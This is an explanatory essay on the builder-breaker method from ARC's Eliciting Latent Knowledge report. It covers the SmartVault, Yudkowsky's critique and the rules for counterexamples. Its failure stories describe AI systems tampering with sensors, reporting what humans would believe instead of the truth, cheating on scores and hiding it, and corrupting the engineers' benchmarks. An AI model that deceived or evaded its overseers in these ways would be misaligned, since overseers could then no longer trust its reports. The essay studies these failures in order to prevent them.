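# The builder-breaker method: searching for counterexamples as a way to find hard problems in AI alignment

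## The dispute over who can find hard alignment problems

The builder-breaker method is a way of searching for problems in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. Researchers play it on paper as a game in which a builder proposes a way to train an AI and a breaker describes a plausible situation where the resulting AI goes badly wrong. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, built its early work around this game. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is the fullest record of it, a long series of proposals, each with a case in which it fails.

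Six months later Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about advanced AI, wrote that he did not know how to train other people to notice the deadly flaws in alignment plans. He also saw little sign that anyone else was noticing them unprompted. A game with simple rules that reliably turned up such flaws would be evidence against these claims, though it might not count equally against both.

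### Alignment, and why anyone works on it with pen and paper

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, told the AI safety podcast host Daniel Filan in December 2021 that an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what you want it to do. This definition concerns the AI's aims rather than its skill, so an AI that botches a job while trying to help is still aligned. In the standard example of misalignment, an AI wants as many paperclips as possible, humanity wants to flourish, and the more competent party gets more of what it wants from the compromise. Christiano expects machines to do nearly all important mental work eventually. He compared a misaligned future to a world with ten bad employees for every human, where people have nobody else to give the work to and the employees can stop them from taking it back.

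Engineers train a modern AI model rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They choose examples and a loss function, a formula that scores how far the model's outputs fall from the wanted ones. An automatic procedure called gradient descent then repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers in whatever direction improves the score. A training strategy consists of the data, the loss function and any penalties that the designers add to steer the result. It constrains what the model does on the training examples but does not settle how the model will behave on anything else, so two models with equally good training scores can act very differently afterwards. Most of the problems in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (usually called the ELK report) arise because training leaves this other behaviour undetermined.

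Christiano and colleagues argue for looking for flaws in an alignment strategy before building it, although people usually learn what is wrong with a design by building it and watching it fail. They point out that a strategy may work on AI of roughly human ability and stop working soon afterwards, for instance because it relied on the AI being unable to outsmart its overseers. If progress is fast at that stage, nobody will have time to invent a replacement, and clear warnings may not arrive until the danger is close. They also think working on paper could be faster, because a researcher can discard an idea after thinking through a greatly simplified world, without waiting for an experiment.

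Many researchers would rather wait for experimental evidence, and their case has grown stronger since 2021 because developers have released powerful models in small steps, with time to study each one. In *No, alignment isn't solved*, an early 2026 article in Transformer, Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, argues that safeguards can evolve step by step along with the models. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who had left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work, says in the same article that people can fail at alignment many times and still be fine. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI drives humanity extinct from 40–50% to 5–8%. Yudkowsky still fears that there will be too little time to iterate.

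Christiano sits somewhere between these camps. In 2021 he told Filan it was fairly plausible that a careful team using existing methods would get a good outcome, and that in such a world he ought to be helping people apply what they already knew. By 2026 he sounded more alarmed. In the lecture series *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build as fast and as easily as they can. He pointed to models that cheat to get high scores and that sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise the cheating. This evidence both weakens and strengthens the case for working on paper. Researchers no longer have to imagine every failure, since real systems now supply some. But the ELK report's arguments give reason to fear exactly this kind of patch, which teaches a model to hide the fault,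 and repeated testing may not expose it.

### ARC and Paul Christiano

Christiano is an unusual person to do this by thought alone, because he helped to create the standard practical technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that they rate highly. The OpenAI Foundation credited him with foundational work on RLHF when it appointed him to its board in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. According to his own biography, his doctorate is in statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when a pattern learned from examples will hold for new ones. He founded ARC in 2021 (EA Forum, 2022) and is again its executive director, after serving as head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. Rob Wiblin, who introduces the 2026 lectures, describes ARC's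 present work as a theoretical backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail completely.

The idea of a backup plan was there from the start. Christiano told Filan he saw about a 50-50 chance of finding a good general algorithm on paper, and that he would probably know by the end of 2022 if the work was going nowhere.

### The SmartVault

The ELK report is named after the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means training a model to report honestly what it knows, including things humans cannot check. Christiano and colleagues introduce the problem with a made-up security system.

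The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond. Its many sensors and actuators (moving parts that can lock, block or grab) combine in ways too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI operates them. The core of this AI is the predictor, a model that takes the current camera view and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People watch predicted videos and judge whether the outcome is good, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. The system then searches through many action sequences for one whose predicted video would be rated highly.

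Suppose the search finds a long, baffling sequence of actions in which a robber takes the diamond, but the predicted video still shows it safe on its pedestal because one of the actions tampered with the camera or left a fake behind. A human who sees the video gives the plan full marks. This can happen even if the AI has no wish to deceive, because plans are scored by how they look on screen, and one that only preserves the picture gets the same score as one that keeps the diamond. RLHF has the same weakness, since its score also depends on what people think when they see the result.

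Christiano and colleagues agree that adding more cameras and other independent sensors is worthwhile, but they don't want to rely on them. A sufficiently capable system may find plans that defeat all the sensors together. Whether it can depends on luck, and nobody knows the answer in advance. They also don't want the owner to have to keep adding cameras to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. And they don't expect everyone to refrain from building systems that pick incomprehensible plans by their predicted results. If such systems work very well, somebody will have strong reasons to build one.

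Their preferred approach starts from the predictor's correct forecast that the camera would go on showing a diamond after the theft. The predictor could hardly have made that forecast without representing, somewhere in its calculations, that something had happened to the camera. In that sense, it already has information about the tampering that the owner can't see on the screen. If people could ask whether the diamond was still on the pedestal and get a truthful no, they could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked. The question is also easy to state and raises no philosophical puzzles, so a false answer would be clearly false.

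The reporter, an extra output attached to the predictor, would answer such questions. It shares all the computation the predictor uses to figure out what is going on. Training it is difficult because people can supply reliable answers only for situations they understand. The natural first attempt is to let a weak AI run the vault, collect scenes in which any tampering is obvious, and train the reporter on those, in the hope that it will stay honest in scenes that no human can follow.

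To see what might go wrong with that hope, Christiano and colleagues use Bayes nets to model how the predictor and the human reason. A Bayes net is a diagram in which each node stands for a feature of the world, such as the voltage on a wire or the location of the diamond, and each arrow shows that one feature depends on another. Given the values of a few nodes, one can calculate the probability of each possible value of the others.

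The human and the predictor may have very different nets. A human might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The owner wants a direct translator, a reporter that would convert the predictor's conclusions into human terms by finding the point where the diamond is and reporting which of the human's descriptions fits. But training might instead produce a human simulator, a reporter that answers with what a human would believe after seeing the same video and actions. The two give the same answers, and so get the same scores, on every scene that humans judge correctly. They differ when a theft fools people, because the human simulator then reports that the diamond is safe.

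Christiano and colleagues say that nothing in the recipe rules out the human simulator, though they do not claim that training would produce it. For them, that possibility is enough reason for the builder to keep working.

### Yudkowsky's challenge

Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" in June 2022. The essay gives 43 numbered reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities, will kill everyone. Most of the points concern the technical problem. He argues that people must get alignment right on the first attempt with a dangerously capable system, because a failure would leave nobody alive to try again. Points 37 to 43 are about the people who study these systems.

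In point 37, Yudkowsky describes how a young field normally matures. Bright newcomers attack a hard problem with great confidence and fail, and some of them become cynical veterans who warn the next generation. If the first serious failure in alignment kills everyone, researchers have to acquire that cynicism without failing first, and Yudkowsky sees few who have. In point 38 he complains that the field attracts people to problems on which they can appear to succeed, and that it has no way to recognise real progress if any occurred. In point 40 he rejects the idea of hiring famous researchers from other sciences. They became famous in fields where results quickly show who is right, and he doubts that they would know where the difficulties in alignment lie, or that their funders could tell good work from bad.

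Three of the points bear directly on the builder-breaker game. In point 39 Yudkowsky says that he worked out his list without anyone prompting him, and that he does not understand the ability to notice lethal difficulties in this way or know how to train others in it. He guesses that it has something to do with "security mindset", the habit of thinking about a system as an attacker would, and with a refusal to play out familiar scripts. In point 41 he counts as a peer only someone who could have written the list from scratch without help, not someone who reads it and agrees. Because nobody had published such a list before he did, he concludes that he was still the only person able to write one, an inference that Christiano disputes. Yudkowsky allows that others might have had the knowledge but been unable to write it up clearly, though he is not hopeful about this. He adds that some of his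 analysis is surely mistaken, and that finding and fixing the mistakes would take the same ability as writing the list.

In point 42, he complains that nobody has a plan that survives his first look. In point 43, he describes what a surviving world would look like. Its leading people would search for flaws in their own plans, rather than propose solutions and leave it to others to refute them. One person can play both roles in the builder-breaker game, so it doesn't require the division he objects to, though it may seem to. Christiano told Filan that he alternates between the two roles in his own working day. He tries to imagine a situation in which an AI would try to kill everyone despite all the techniques he has, then tries to design an algorithm that handles it, then looks for the next situation.

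He gave that description, and ARC published the ELK report, before Yudkowsky's list appeared, so the report was neither a reply to the list nor designed to test whether the skill of finding flaws can spread. Both men thought there was something to fear. Christiano told Filan that he differed from the researchers around MIRI chiefly over whether the search could succeed. He hoped it would end with an algorithm for which no one could tell a convincing story of disaster, while they expected years of searching without progress. Yudkowsky, like other pessimists, thinks it very unlikely that anyone will solve alignment in time. Someone who shares that forecast can still believe that a game is a good way to find flaws in a plan.

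### Three separate questions

Yudkowsky's points combine several claims that could be true or false independently. They all concern hard problems, meaning difficulties that defeat whole classes of alignment strategies rather than easily fixed flaws in a single proposal.

A single clear case would show that someone outside Yudkowsky's circle can find hard alignment problems. But the case has to be that person's own discovery, which is hard to establish in a small field where everyone reads everyone else's work. Christiano and colleagues say that many researchers had pointed to problems like theirs over the previous ten years. They claim to have made the problem more precise and to have shown why it is difficult. How much of that counts as finding the problem is open to argument.

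A list of good discoveries is limited evidence that a procedure can find hard alignment problems, because talented people will find some whatever procedure they follow, and observers will then credit the procedure. To judge the procedure, one has to know whether the rules of the game led the players to each flaw, or whether someone with the opaque ability described in point 39 simply saw it and wrote it up in the game's format afterwards.

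It is unclear whether the people who developed the procedure can teach it. It might work only for them, if playing the breaker well takes judgment that the written rules leave out. Better evidence would be newcomers who learn the game and then find flaws that their teachers missed. Even that would not show that the rules were responsible, because people can also pass on a skill without a procedure, as masters have always done with apprentices. Somebody also has to judge whether the flaws are real, and if Yudkowsky is right in point 38 that the field cannot recognise progress when it happens, the approval of other alignment researchers will not persuade him.

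## How the builder-breaker game is played

The rules fit on half a page, and a newcomer could learn them in a few minutes. Christiano and colleagues divide a round into five moves:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, a simplified hypothetical world in which the strategy might fail. It is chiefly an account of how the model and the humans reason.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce in that world.
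4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce there instead.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible, either by asking for more detail until a contradiction appears or by showing that training would produce the wanted reporter after all.

If the builder's argument succeeds, the strategy survives for now and the breaker looks for another test case. If it fails, the breaker has a counterexample and the builder needs a new strategy. Before that, the players often return to the third move so that the builder can revise the description of the wanted reporter, perhaps borrowing an idea from the bad reporter. They move on once neither has anything to add.

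The breaker's win depends on the third move. If nobody could say how a good reporter would behave in the test case, a failure there would be poor evidence against the strategy, because other strategies might not do any better.

The game has no referee. Christiano and colleagues usually stop when they feel they know who is going to win, which is reasonable only if both players want the right answer more than they want to win. For this reason, the researcher Abram Demski finds it more fruitful to treat the game as cooperative in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. He also considers it similar to the ordinary method of philosophy, where one person offers a theory and another looks for a case that it gets wrong. ARC's version differs mostly in its subject matter, since the theories are recipes for training an AI and the cases describe how a mind might work.

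### The first round

The builder first proposes the strategy already described for the SmartVault, which is to train the reporter on scenes that people can understand and hope that it also answers honestly about the others. This might work because the predictor has to infer what is happening before it can forecast the video, so the most natural way for the reporter to answer questions may be to put those inferences into words.

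The breaker then describes a world, but only the parts of it that could affect the result, such as how the predictor makes its forecasts and how people label the training scenes. In this test case, the predictor and the people both use inference in a Bayes net, but their nets are different.

The predictor starts with the values of two nodes, the first part of the video and the sequence of actions. It uses these to compute how probable each combination of values is for all the other nodes, then predicts the second part of the video. Any tampering that affects the prediction must be represented somewhere among those other nodes. The human labeller watches both parts of the video and knows the actions, but interprets them with a net that may be unable to represent what really happened. The labeller infers the likely values of the nodes in that net, then answers each question using the relevant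 nodes.

In the third move, the builder describes the direct translator, which calculates each node in the human's net from nodes in the predictor's net. Christiano and colleagues say they don't know in general what these calculations should be, or even why anyone should expect them to exist. Their rough idea is that both nets predict well because both correspond to the same reality, so a translation would go from the predictor's net to reality and from there to the human's net. The breaker can easily avoid this question by choosing test cases in which the right translation is clear, such as the location of a diamond.

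The breaker replies with the human simulator, which takes the first part of the video, the actions and the forecast of the second part from the predictor. It ignores the predictor's other nodes, including any that record tampering, and runs the human's own inference on the inputs it took. It fills in the human's net with what a person would believe after watching the video, while the direct translator fills in what the person ought to believe. Both fit the labels equally well on the training scenes, so gradient descent on those labels doesn't favour either.

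In the fifth move, the builder could object that real models are not this tidy. A trained model probably uses a jumble of rules of thumb, partial models for different situations and methods that nobody has thought of. Christiano and colleagues raise this objection and reject it. They argue that a model could reason in the tidy way at least some of the time, and that nothing in the test case is impossible. They also think it would be odd for a strategy to produce an honest reporter for a messy predictor and a dishonest one for a simple predictor. They concede that messiness could make the strategy fail only at a larger model size. In their caricature, a method works on tidy Bayes nets with up to a billion parameters (the numbers that specify the net) and on realistic models with up to a trillion. The builder still has no argument that gradient descent would find the direct translator, so the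 breaker wins and the builder has to propose something else.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses the names of the two reporters to explain the problem. It then proposes training language models under a range of weaker and stronger evaluators.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalize the round mathematically. They use causal influence diagrams, which resemble Bayes nets but have extra nodes for an agent's decisions and the score it receives. In their setting, an evaluator rewards each answer that matches its own best guess about the truth. Suppose the evaluator never errs during training but would err in some situation outside it, and the training strategy does not distinguish among the agents that perform as well as possible in training. They prove that the strategy may then produce an agent that reports what the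 evaluator would guess instead of what the agent itself believes. In their example, a model learns to tell correct code from faulty code using an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the model might learn to predict either whether the code works or what the engineer would say, and the difference appears only on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to spot.

Like the breaker's argument, the theorem shows that the bad result is possible, but not how likely it is. It also shows that the breaker assumed more than this round required. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and that the evaluator makes mistakes only because it can't see some of them. The two reporters can therefore tie even if the human and the predictor share a picture of the world. The mismatch between their nets matters more in later rounds,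 when the builder tries to help people better understand what the predictor knows. The builder still has an option, because the theorem doesn't apply to a strategy that favours honest agents over others with equally good training scores. Much of the ELK report is a search for such a strategy.

### What happens when people label scenes wrongly

The round assumed that all the training labels are correct, which helps the builder. Suppose instead that people label 1,000 scenes by whether the diamond is still there, and they get 10 wrong, each time because a reflection in the glass looks like a diamond. The loss function adds one point whenever the reporter disagrees with a label.

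| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of the 1,000 labels are wrong | 10 points | 0 points |
| All 1,000 labels are right | 0 points | 0 points |

The direct translator always gives the true answer, so it disagrees with the 10 bad labels. The human simulator makes the same mistake about the reflection that people do, so it agrees with all 1,000. Training therefore favours the human simulator. When the labels are perfect, both reporters match all of them, and the choice between the two depends on something other than the labels.

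The shared cause of the mistakes matters. If the labellers had pressed the wrong button 10 times at random, a reporter that imitates human reasoning could not have predicted when, and both reporters would score 10. Friedl and colleagues prove in another theorem that if the evaluator's training mistakes follow a pattern that an agent can learn, then every agent that performs as well as possible will report the evaluator's guesses.

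Some researchers regard such mistakes as the main obstacle to training the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues cite an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, who seemed tentatively hopeful about the problem for the AI of the time but expected trouble with sufficiently powerful systems. Christiano and colleagues set the problem aside, partly because they see several ways to reduce the damage. One is a more forgiving loss function, which penalises an answer only if a human finds it clearly worse than some alternative. It would usually not penalise an honest answer for differing from the labeller's.

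They also expect that a strategy which produced the direct translator from perfect labels would tolerate some bad ones. In the made-up example, if the builder found a penalty that added 15 points to the human simulator's total and none to the direct translator's, the direct translator would still win with the lower total, 10 points to 15, despite the mistakes. Nobody can tell how many mistakes are too many until such a penalty is found, so it makes sense to start with perfect labels. This also strengthens the breaker's case, since a strategy that fails with perfect labels would only do worse with mistakes of this kind.

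### How much detail the players give

Players can leave out details as long as they can supply them on request. In the first round, the builder didn't specify the size of the model or the exact loss function, and the breaker didn't list the nodes in either net. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a mathematician who leaves a proof informal because it could be made rigorous. If a vague counterexample turned out to have no precise version, the researchers would take it as a sign that they had trusted their intuitions too far.

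One appendix of "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is unusually detailed. It moves the problem to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to three fixed rules. The predictor knows the rules and reasons about individual cells. The people in this world see only the total number of live cells in each large block, and they explain the changing totals by imagining objects with a size and a typical movement. One of these objects, which has size 5 and moves diagonally, is actually a particular pattern of cells.

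Someone might ask how likely this object is to be at a given place and time. The direct translator looks up the pattern of cells that corresponds to the object and adds up the predictor's probabilities for every history in which that pattern appears there. The human simulator reduces each history to the totals that people would see, works out what they would infer from those totals, and reports the probability they would give to the object being there. Christiano and colleagues write each reporter as a few lines of pseudocode. This is good evidence that the distinction between them doesn't depend on a vague idea of what a model "knows", although a grid with three rules is much simpler than a trained neural network.

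### How Christiano plays from day to day

The five moves are a more structured version of how Christiano was already working before the ELK report. His earlier essay *My research methodology* (2021) applies the same approach to alignment in general. He rejects a strategy if he can tell a plausible story in which it leads to an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He also rejects it if the resulting AI could not compete with one trained without regard to alignment, because people would then be tempted to use the unaligned one.

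Christiano keeps a set of strategies and a set of failure stories, and chooses what to do next based on the current state of both rather than taking turns in a fixed order. He prefers to attack a whole class of strategies at once. One class uses AI assistants to help people judge a plan, for example by pointing out consequences they have missed or by arguing against each other. His failure story for this class is that gradient descent may find a useful model of the world through a process too complicated to divide into pieces that assistants could handle. The assistants then couldn't tell people about events that the model predicts but no camera shows. If this could happen, it would affect every version of the idea, so he doesn't need to examine them one by one.

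When he can't find a story in which a class of strategies fails, he fills in the details of the strategy, because a concrete proposal is easier to attack than a vague one. If he can specify it completely and still can't see how it would fail, the next step is to build it and run experiments. More often, every strategy he has looks doomed, and he studies the failure stories for hints about what a better strategy would have to do.

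If he can't think of a new strategy, he goes back to the failure stories and checks whether they make sense. His example is imitative generalisation, a proposal to search for a model of the world that people can understand and can use to make good predictions. In his first failure story, the AI simulates the world atom by atom and uses the simulation to predict the video. The model would need extra statements to connect the atoms with diamonds or people, but the search would leave these out because they would complicate the model without improving its predictions. He then noticed that this story was impossible, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. But he could repair the story by supposing that the AI uses a simpler model that is merely strange to humans, and this brought back the same problem.

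Sometimes he finds on this closer look that a story depends on something he is willing to rule out, so he adds an explicit assumption about the world and drops every story that violates it. One of his examples is the strategy-stealing assumption, roughly that people with aligned AI can use any method of gaining influence that an unaligned AI could use. The game can then continue, but a strategy that later survives is safe only if the assumption is true.

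In a comment on the essay, the researcher Rohin Shah asked how Christiano knows that a failure story is convincing enough to make him look for a different strategy. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. But he also said that he had probably always been able to tell some failure story about iterated amplification, one of the methods that use AI assistants, and that as late as mid-2017 he thought something like it might work without too many big changes. He sees no clear line between changing a strategy and replacing it. So although one counterexample is enough to rule out a strategy under the written rule, players still have to judge whether to repair the strategy or give it up, and the five moves don't cover how to decide.

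### Two ways to succeed

One of the two outcomes Christiano counts as success is a precise strategy that nobody can break. He doesn't expect a proof that it is safe, only convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a plausible failure story. Experiments could still reveal a fault everyone had missed, and he expects far more practical work than theoretical work even if the theory goes very well.

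The second is a general account of why alignment might be impossible. If Christiano has many failure stories and no new strategies, he tries to combine the stories into one that explains them all. The ELK report describes a narrower version of this aim, which is to find a test case that defeats every strategy its authors can think of and makes them doubt that ELK can be solved at all. Christiano considers a general account worth having because he thinks people in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or see clearly why they can't. Such an account could also show which further facts about the world a solution to alignment would have to rely on.

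In *My research methodology* he puts the chance of the first outcome at 25–50%, so by his estimate the search for a strategy is at least as likely to fail as to succeed. He thinks that if it fails, the work would probably still identify some simple situations in which misalignment feels inevitable. These situations are hard problems in the sense that matters for the dispute with Yudkowsky, and the game could find them without producing a solution. But a long run of defeated strategies isn't enough to establish a hard problem, because the builders may just have lacked imagination. The breaker also has to explain what the defeated strategies had in common and why the next one is likely to share it.

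### Starting from the AI's abilities

In the five-move game, the breaker responds to a strategy that has already been proposed. ARC has also worked in the opposite direction. Christiano explained this in 2022 in comments on an essay by Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI. Soares argued that most alignment research neglects what he calls the sharp left turn, a point at which an AI's abilities begin to work far beyond the situations it was trained in, but whatever kept it aligned does not work there.

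Christiano replied that ARC's daily work included looking for gaps of this kind. The researchers write down a specific way an ability could carry over to situations far from training. For example, an AI might have learned a model of cause and effect that stays accurate in new surroundings, or it might keep learning by trial and error after its release. It might also reason from true premises by valid steps, in longer chains than it ever used in training. The researchers then ask whether a given alignment method would carry over along with the ability.

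Logical reasoning shows what such a gap could look like. Suppose a model has trained only on arguments of up to 10 steps, which people can check, and now produces one of 1,000 steps. If every step is valid and the premises are true, the conclusion is true however long the argument is, so the model's reasoning ability carries over to long arguments, but the reporter may not. For short arguments, the model's conclusion matches the one a human would accept, so training doesn't determine which of the two the reporter will give when they differ, as they may for long arguments.

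The researchers list every gap they find. They concentrate on the gaps that known techniques seem least likely to close, and either try to invent a technique that would close them or look for a general reason why none could. A concrete description of how an AI might think is therefore enough to start the search, even if no builder has a promising new strategy. Christiano complained that Soares had not explained how the sharp left turn would happen in enough detail for ARC to test its methods against it.

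## What counts as a counterexample

The breaker can't win a round just by describing something strange. For a counterexample to an ELK strategy, Christiano and colleagues require a case in which the model gives a clearly bad answer despite knowing better. The breaker has to argue three things:

- The model understands the question. It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
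- The answer is unambiguously wrong. This usually means that the question is about something concrete, and that the situation is a typical example of tampering or theft rather than a borderline one.
- The model knows that the answer is wrong. The best evidence is that the model correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event happened.

Suppose a plan for the SmartVault swaps the diamond for a convincing fake and carries off the original. The predictor has modelled the fake, so it correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond. It can also predict how people use phrases like "diamond" and "still in the room". If the reporter answers that the diamond is still in the room, all three conditions hold and the breaker wins.

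Now suppose the plan replaces the diamond's atoms one by one with other carbon atoms over many years. The original atoms still leave the building, but it is debatable whether anyone has stolen the diamond. The reporter's answer that the diamond is safe isn't clearly wrong, so the breaker can't use this case as a counterexample.

The breaker can sometimes make a borderline case usable by asking a different question. Christiano and colleagues imagine someone replacing a chair piece by piece within a minute, choosing every part to match. It is unclear whether it is still the same chair, but it is plainly false that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. The owner of the vault most needs to know why the scene looks normal, because that is where a normal scene and a faked one differ.

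The third condition relies on the word "knows", which Christiano and colleagues don't formally define. They offer informal tests instead. For example, some feature of the model's computation should reliably track the real event, and this should be part of the reason the model predicts well. If a case passes every test but still leaves room for doubt, the builder may argue that the model didn't really know, and people have to use their judgment. Christiano and colleagues find this unsatisfying but tolerable, because the strategies they have examined all fail in cases where nobody doubts what the model knows. They would count it as significant progress if the players ever had to argue about whether the model knew.

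They call this restricted problem narrow ELK and think solving it may be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them time to become wiser, people can settle the harder questions later. If it ever becomes unclear whether humans are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

### When a failure story is plausible

A breaker who meets all three conditions still needs a test case that the builder can't dismiss. Christiano and colleagues accept any test case, however unlikely, that is logically consistent and physically possible. In *My research methodology*, Christiano treats failure stories the same way. He accepts a story until someone finds a contradiction within it, or between it and what people know about the world.

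This puts most of the burden on the builder. In a later round of the ELK search, the breaker assumes that AI assistants could not teach people everything the predictor has learned without taking far more resources to train than the predictor did. The builder could ask whether people might discover a certain fact by a certain method, and the breaker could answer no every time. Christiano and colleagues admit they don't see how the builder would expose a contradiction in those answers, so the assumption stands.

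The builder challenges a counterexample mainly by asking for more detail. In Christiano's failure story for human feedback, an AI hacks its own cameras and shows people a fiction that they rate highly. To check the story, he imagines engineers training the AI to design a computing cluster. The AI chooses configuration files that open a security hole nobody understands, and sends a harmless-looking email that recruits an outside attacker. It can then corrupt the benchmarks that the engineers use to judge the cluster. Details like these could have exposed a contradiction in the story. Christiano sees none, so he rejects human feedback as a worst-case solution, although he doesn't know whether or when such a failure would happen.

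A counterexample has to be plausible as well as consistent. Suppose a reporter answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it says "banana". It would fit any training data collected before 2022, and nothing about it is impossible. Christiano and colleagues still refuse to consider it, because they expect realistic training penalties to remove this kind of behavior. If they allowed it, the breaker could use the same trick against almost any strategy. Players therefore need some sense of what training could produce, as well as the ability to spot contradictions.

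### The AI that simulates every atom

Christiano's story about imitative generalisation failed the plausibility test and then passed it in a revised form. In the story, the AI predicts the video by simulating the world atom by atom. The search in imitative generalisation favours models that people find plausible in advance and that predict the data well.

The model can get the video from the simulation, perhaps by looking up the simulated atoms that make up a computer's memory, so it predicts every pixel without defining diamonds. Suppose a definition stating which arrangements of atoms are diamonds takes 1,000 bits, and every extra bit halves the model's prior probability (its probability before it is compared with the data). Including the definition then divides the prior probability by 2^1,000 without improving any prediction, so the search leaves it out.

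The contradiction is that the simulation would have to include the computer that runs it. No computer can hold an atom-by-atom description of itself, because storing the position of one atom takes many atoms.

Christiano's repair replaces the simulation with a simpler model that is merely unfamiliar to people. This removes the contradiction, which came from the amount of detail in the simulation, but the failure remains because the model still has no link to human concepts. Christiano allows that the new version might hide another inconsistency, but he has thought about it enough to believe it could happen.

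A commenter on *My research methodology* asked why this would end in disaster, since people would surely notice that they couldn't learn anything they cared about from the model and would have the AI search for another one. Christiano's discussion of a similar case suggests an answer. He also counts it as a failure of the strategy if people refuse to use a model they can't trust, because they lose its valuable predictions and can't compete with those who use it.

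### The case for the worst case, and three objections

Christiano thinks the worst-case standard helps make pen-and-paper research fast. One failure story is enough to discard an idea, and it is often easier to think of one than to work out how an algorithm behaves in practice. Simple or extreme examples are fair tests, because a strategy that should work everywhere must also work in those cases. Researchers don't need to forecast what future AI will look like or how fast it will arrive, as long as they consider a wide enough range of possibilities.

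One commenter doubted that the standard makes the work easier. A strategy passes only if it survives every plausible story, and showing that it does seems to require the understanding of its behaviour that the method was meant to avoid. The commenter also worried that solutions to toy cases wouldn't work on real ones. Christiano replied that researchers can work quickly until they reach a strategy for which failures are hard to imagine, which he thought was a long way off. He suspected that such a strategy would have the right basic shape. Confirming that it works may still be slow.

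The builder in the first round could object, as many people do, that real neural networks are messier than the models in these stories. Christiano answers that he has never seen an alignment method that works because a model is complicated. A larger, messier model is more likely to contain some part with a desirable property, such as an easily interpreted neuron, but less likely to have that property in every part. This is a good reply when a method needs the whole model to behave well. It is weaker when a method needs only one readable signal, such as an internal alarm for tampering, because messiness might make that signal easier to find.

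Others think Christiano has set himself an impossible task, since any algorithm will surely fail under some conditions. His answer rests partly on intuition. He would expect careful programmers to be able to ensure that opening a compressed file never makes a computer record every keystroke and send the record to a stranger, whatever the mathematical facts about compression turn out to be. An AI that searches for ingenious ways to kill its makers seems to him a similarly avoidable mistake. He doesn't have the same intuition about bridges, and sees no reason why anyone should be able to design one that stays up even in the worst case. But he says it would be crazy to be confident based on such intuitions.

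A commenter named Ofer offered a story meant to defeat every competitive strategy that uses AI helpers. A helper must be capable enough to help people build safe models or check them, and simple enough that researchers can rule out dangerous aims in it without relying on another helper. If no model is both, then at some point the researchers train a dangerous helper and have nothing that can catch it. Ofer compares this with evolution, which may have produced no creature between the first mammal and modern humans that met both requirements. Evolution didn't select for such a creature, as Ofer admits, but engineers don't know how to search for such a model either. The analogy makes the story more plausible, but it doesn't show that no suitable helper exists.

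By the worst-case standard, Friedl and colleagues' impossibility proof rules out every strategy that relies only on feedback about the agent's behaviour, even one that would produce an honest agent 99 times out of 100. The proof does not rule out strategies that also look at the model's internal computation, and Christiano and colleagues had already come to think such strategies were necessary.

The most serious objection to the method is Rohin Shah's, that nobody has said when a failure story is good enough to justify abandoning a strategy. A comment summarising the essay for the Alignment Newsletter illustrates the problem with a story. Engineers train a model but overlook some circumstance. The model learns a rule of thumb that works in every circumstance they considered but fails in the one they overlooked, which then occurs. Nobody can think of everything, so the story seems to apply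 to any strategy.

Christiano replied that this is roughly where he starts. He then tries to say what the rule of thumb is, what the circumstance is, and why the combination would kill people. Next he looks for a different model that would score better in training or that gradient descent would find more easily. If there is one, training would probably not produce the dangerous model, so the story fails. He can ask for more detail about any part of the story, but only a limited number of times, because nobody could specify a billion parameters one by one. If the story is still coherent, he accepts it. The commenter answered that this takes a fair amount of intuition and that they couldn't do it yet. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* similarly describes the accounts of the research loop in the ELK report and Christiano's essay as high-level and lacking detail about the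 steps.

Another commenter on *My research methodology* proposed a scale of five levels of caution, and asked where Christiano's method belonged.

| Level | What satisfies the researchers |
|---|---|
| Naive alignment | They can tell a story about how the strategy works. |
| Typical-case alignment | They have tried hard to think of failures, and failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome. |
| Worst-case alignment | They have tried hard and can't think of a plausible failure. |
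| Ordinary paranoia | They have tried hard and can't think of a failure that is logically and physically possible. |
| Security mindset | They can also write out an argument that the strategy won't fail, using concrete premises that each seem highly likely. |

The commenter placed Christiano at the worst-case level, but pointed out that this depends on what "plausible" means. Under a loose standard, his method becomes ordinary paranoia, and under a strict one it becomes typical-case alignment. Christiano agreed that there is a spectrum and saw no need to draw a firm line. He is content if the best remaining failure story becomes gradually less believable until it is obviously absurd. He sees the security mindset as a later stage of the same work. After researchers have searched for a long time without finding a failure story, they can ask why there seems to be none and try to turn the answer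 into an argument.

### Algorithms, cryptography and program synthesis

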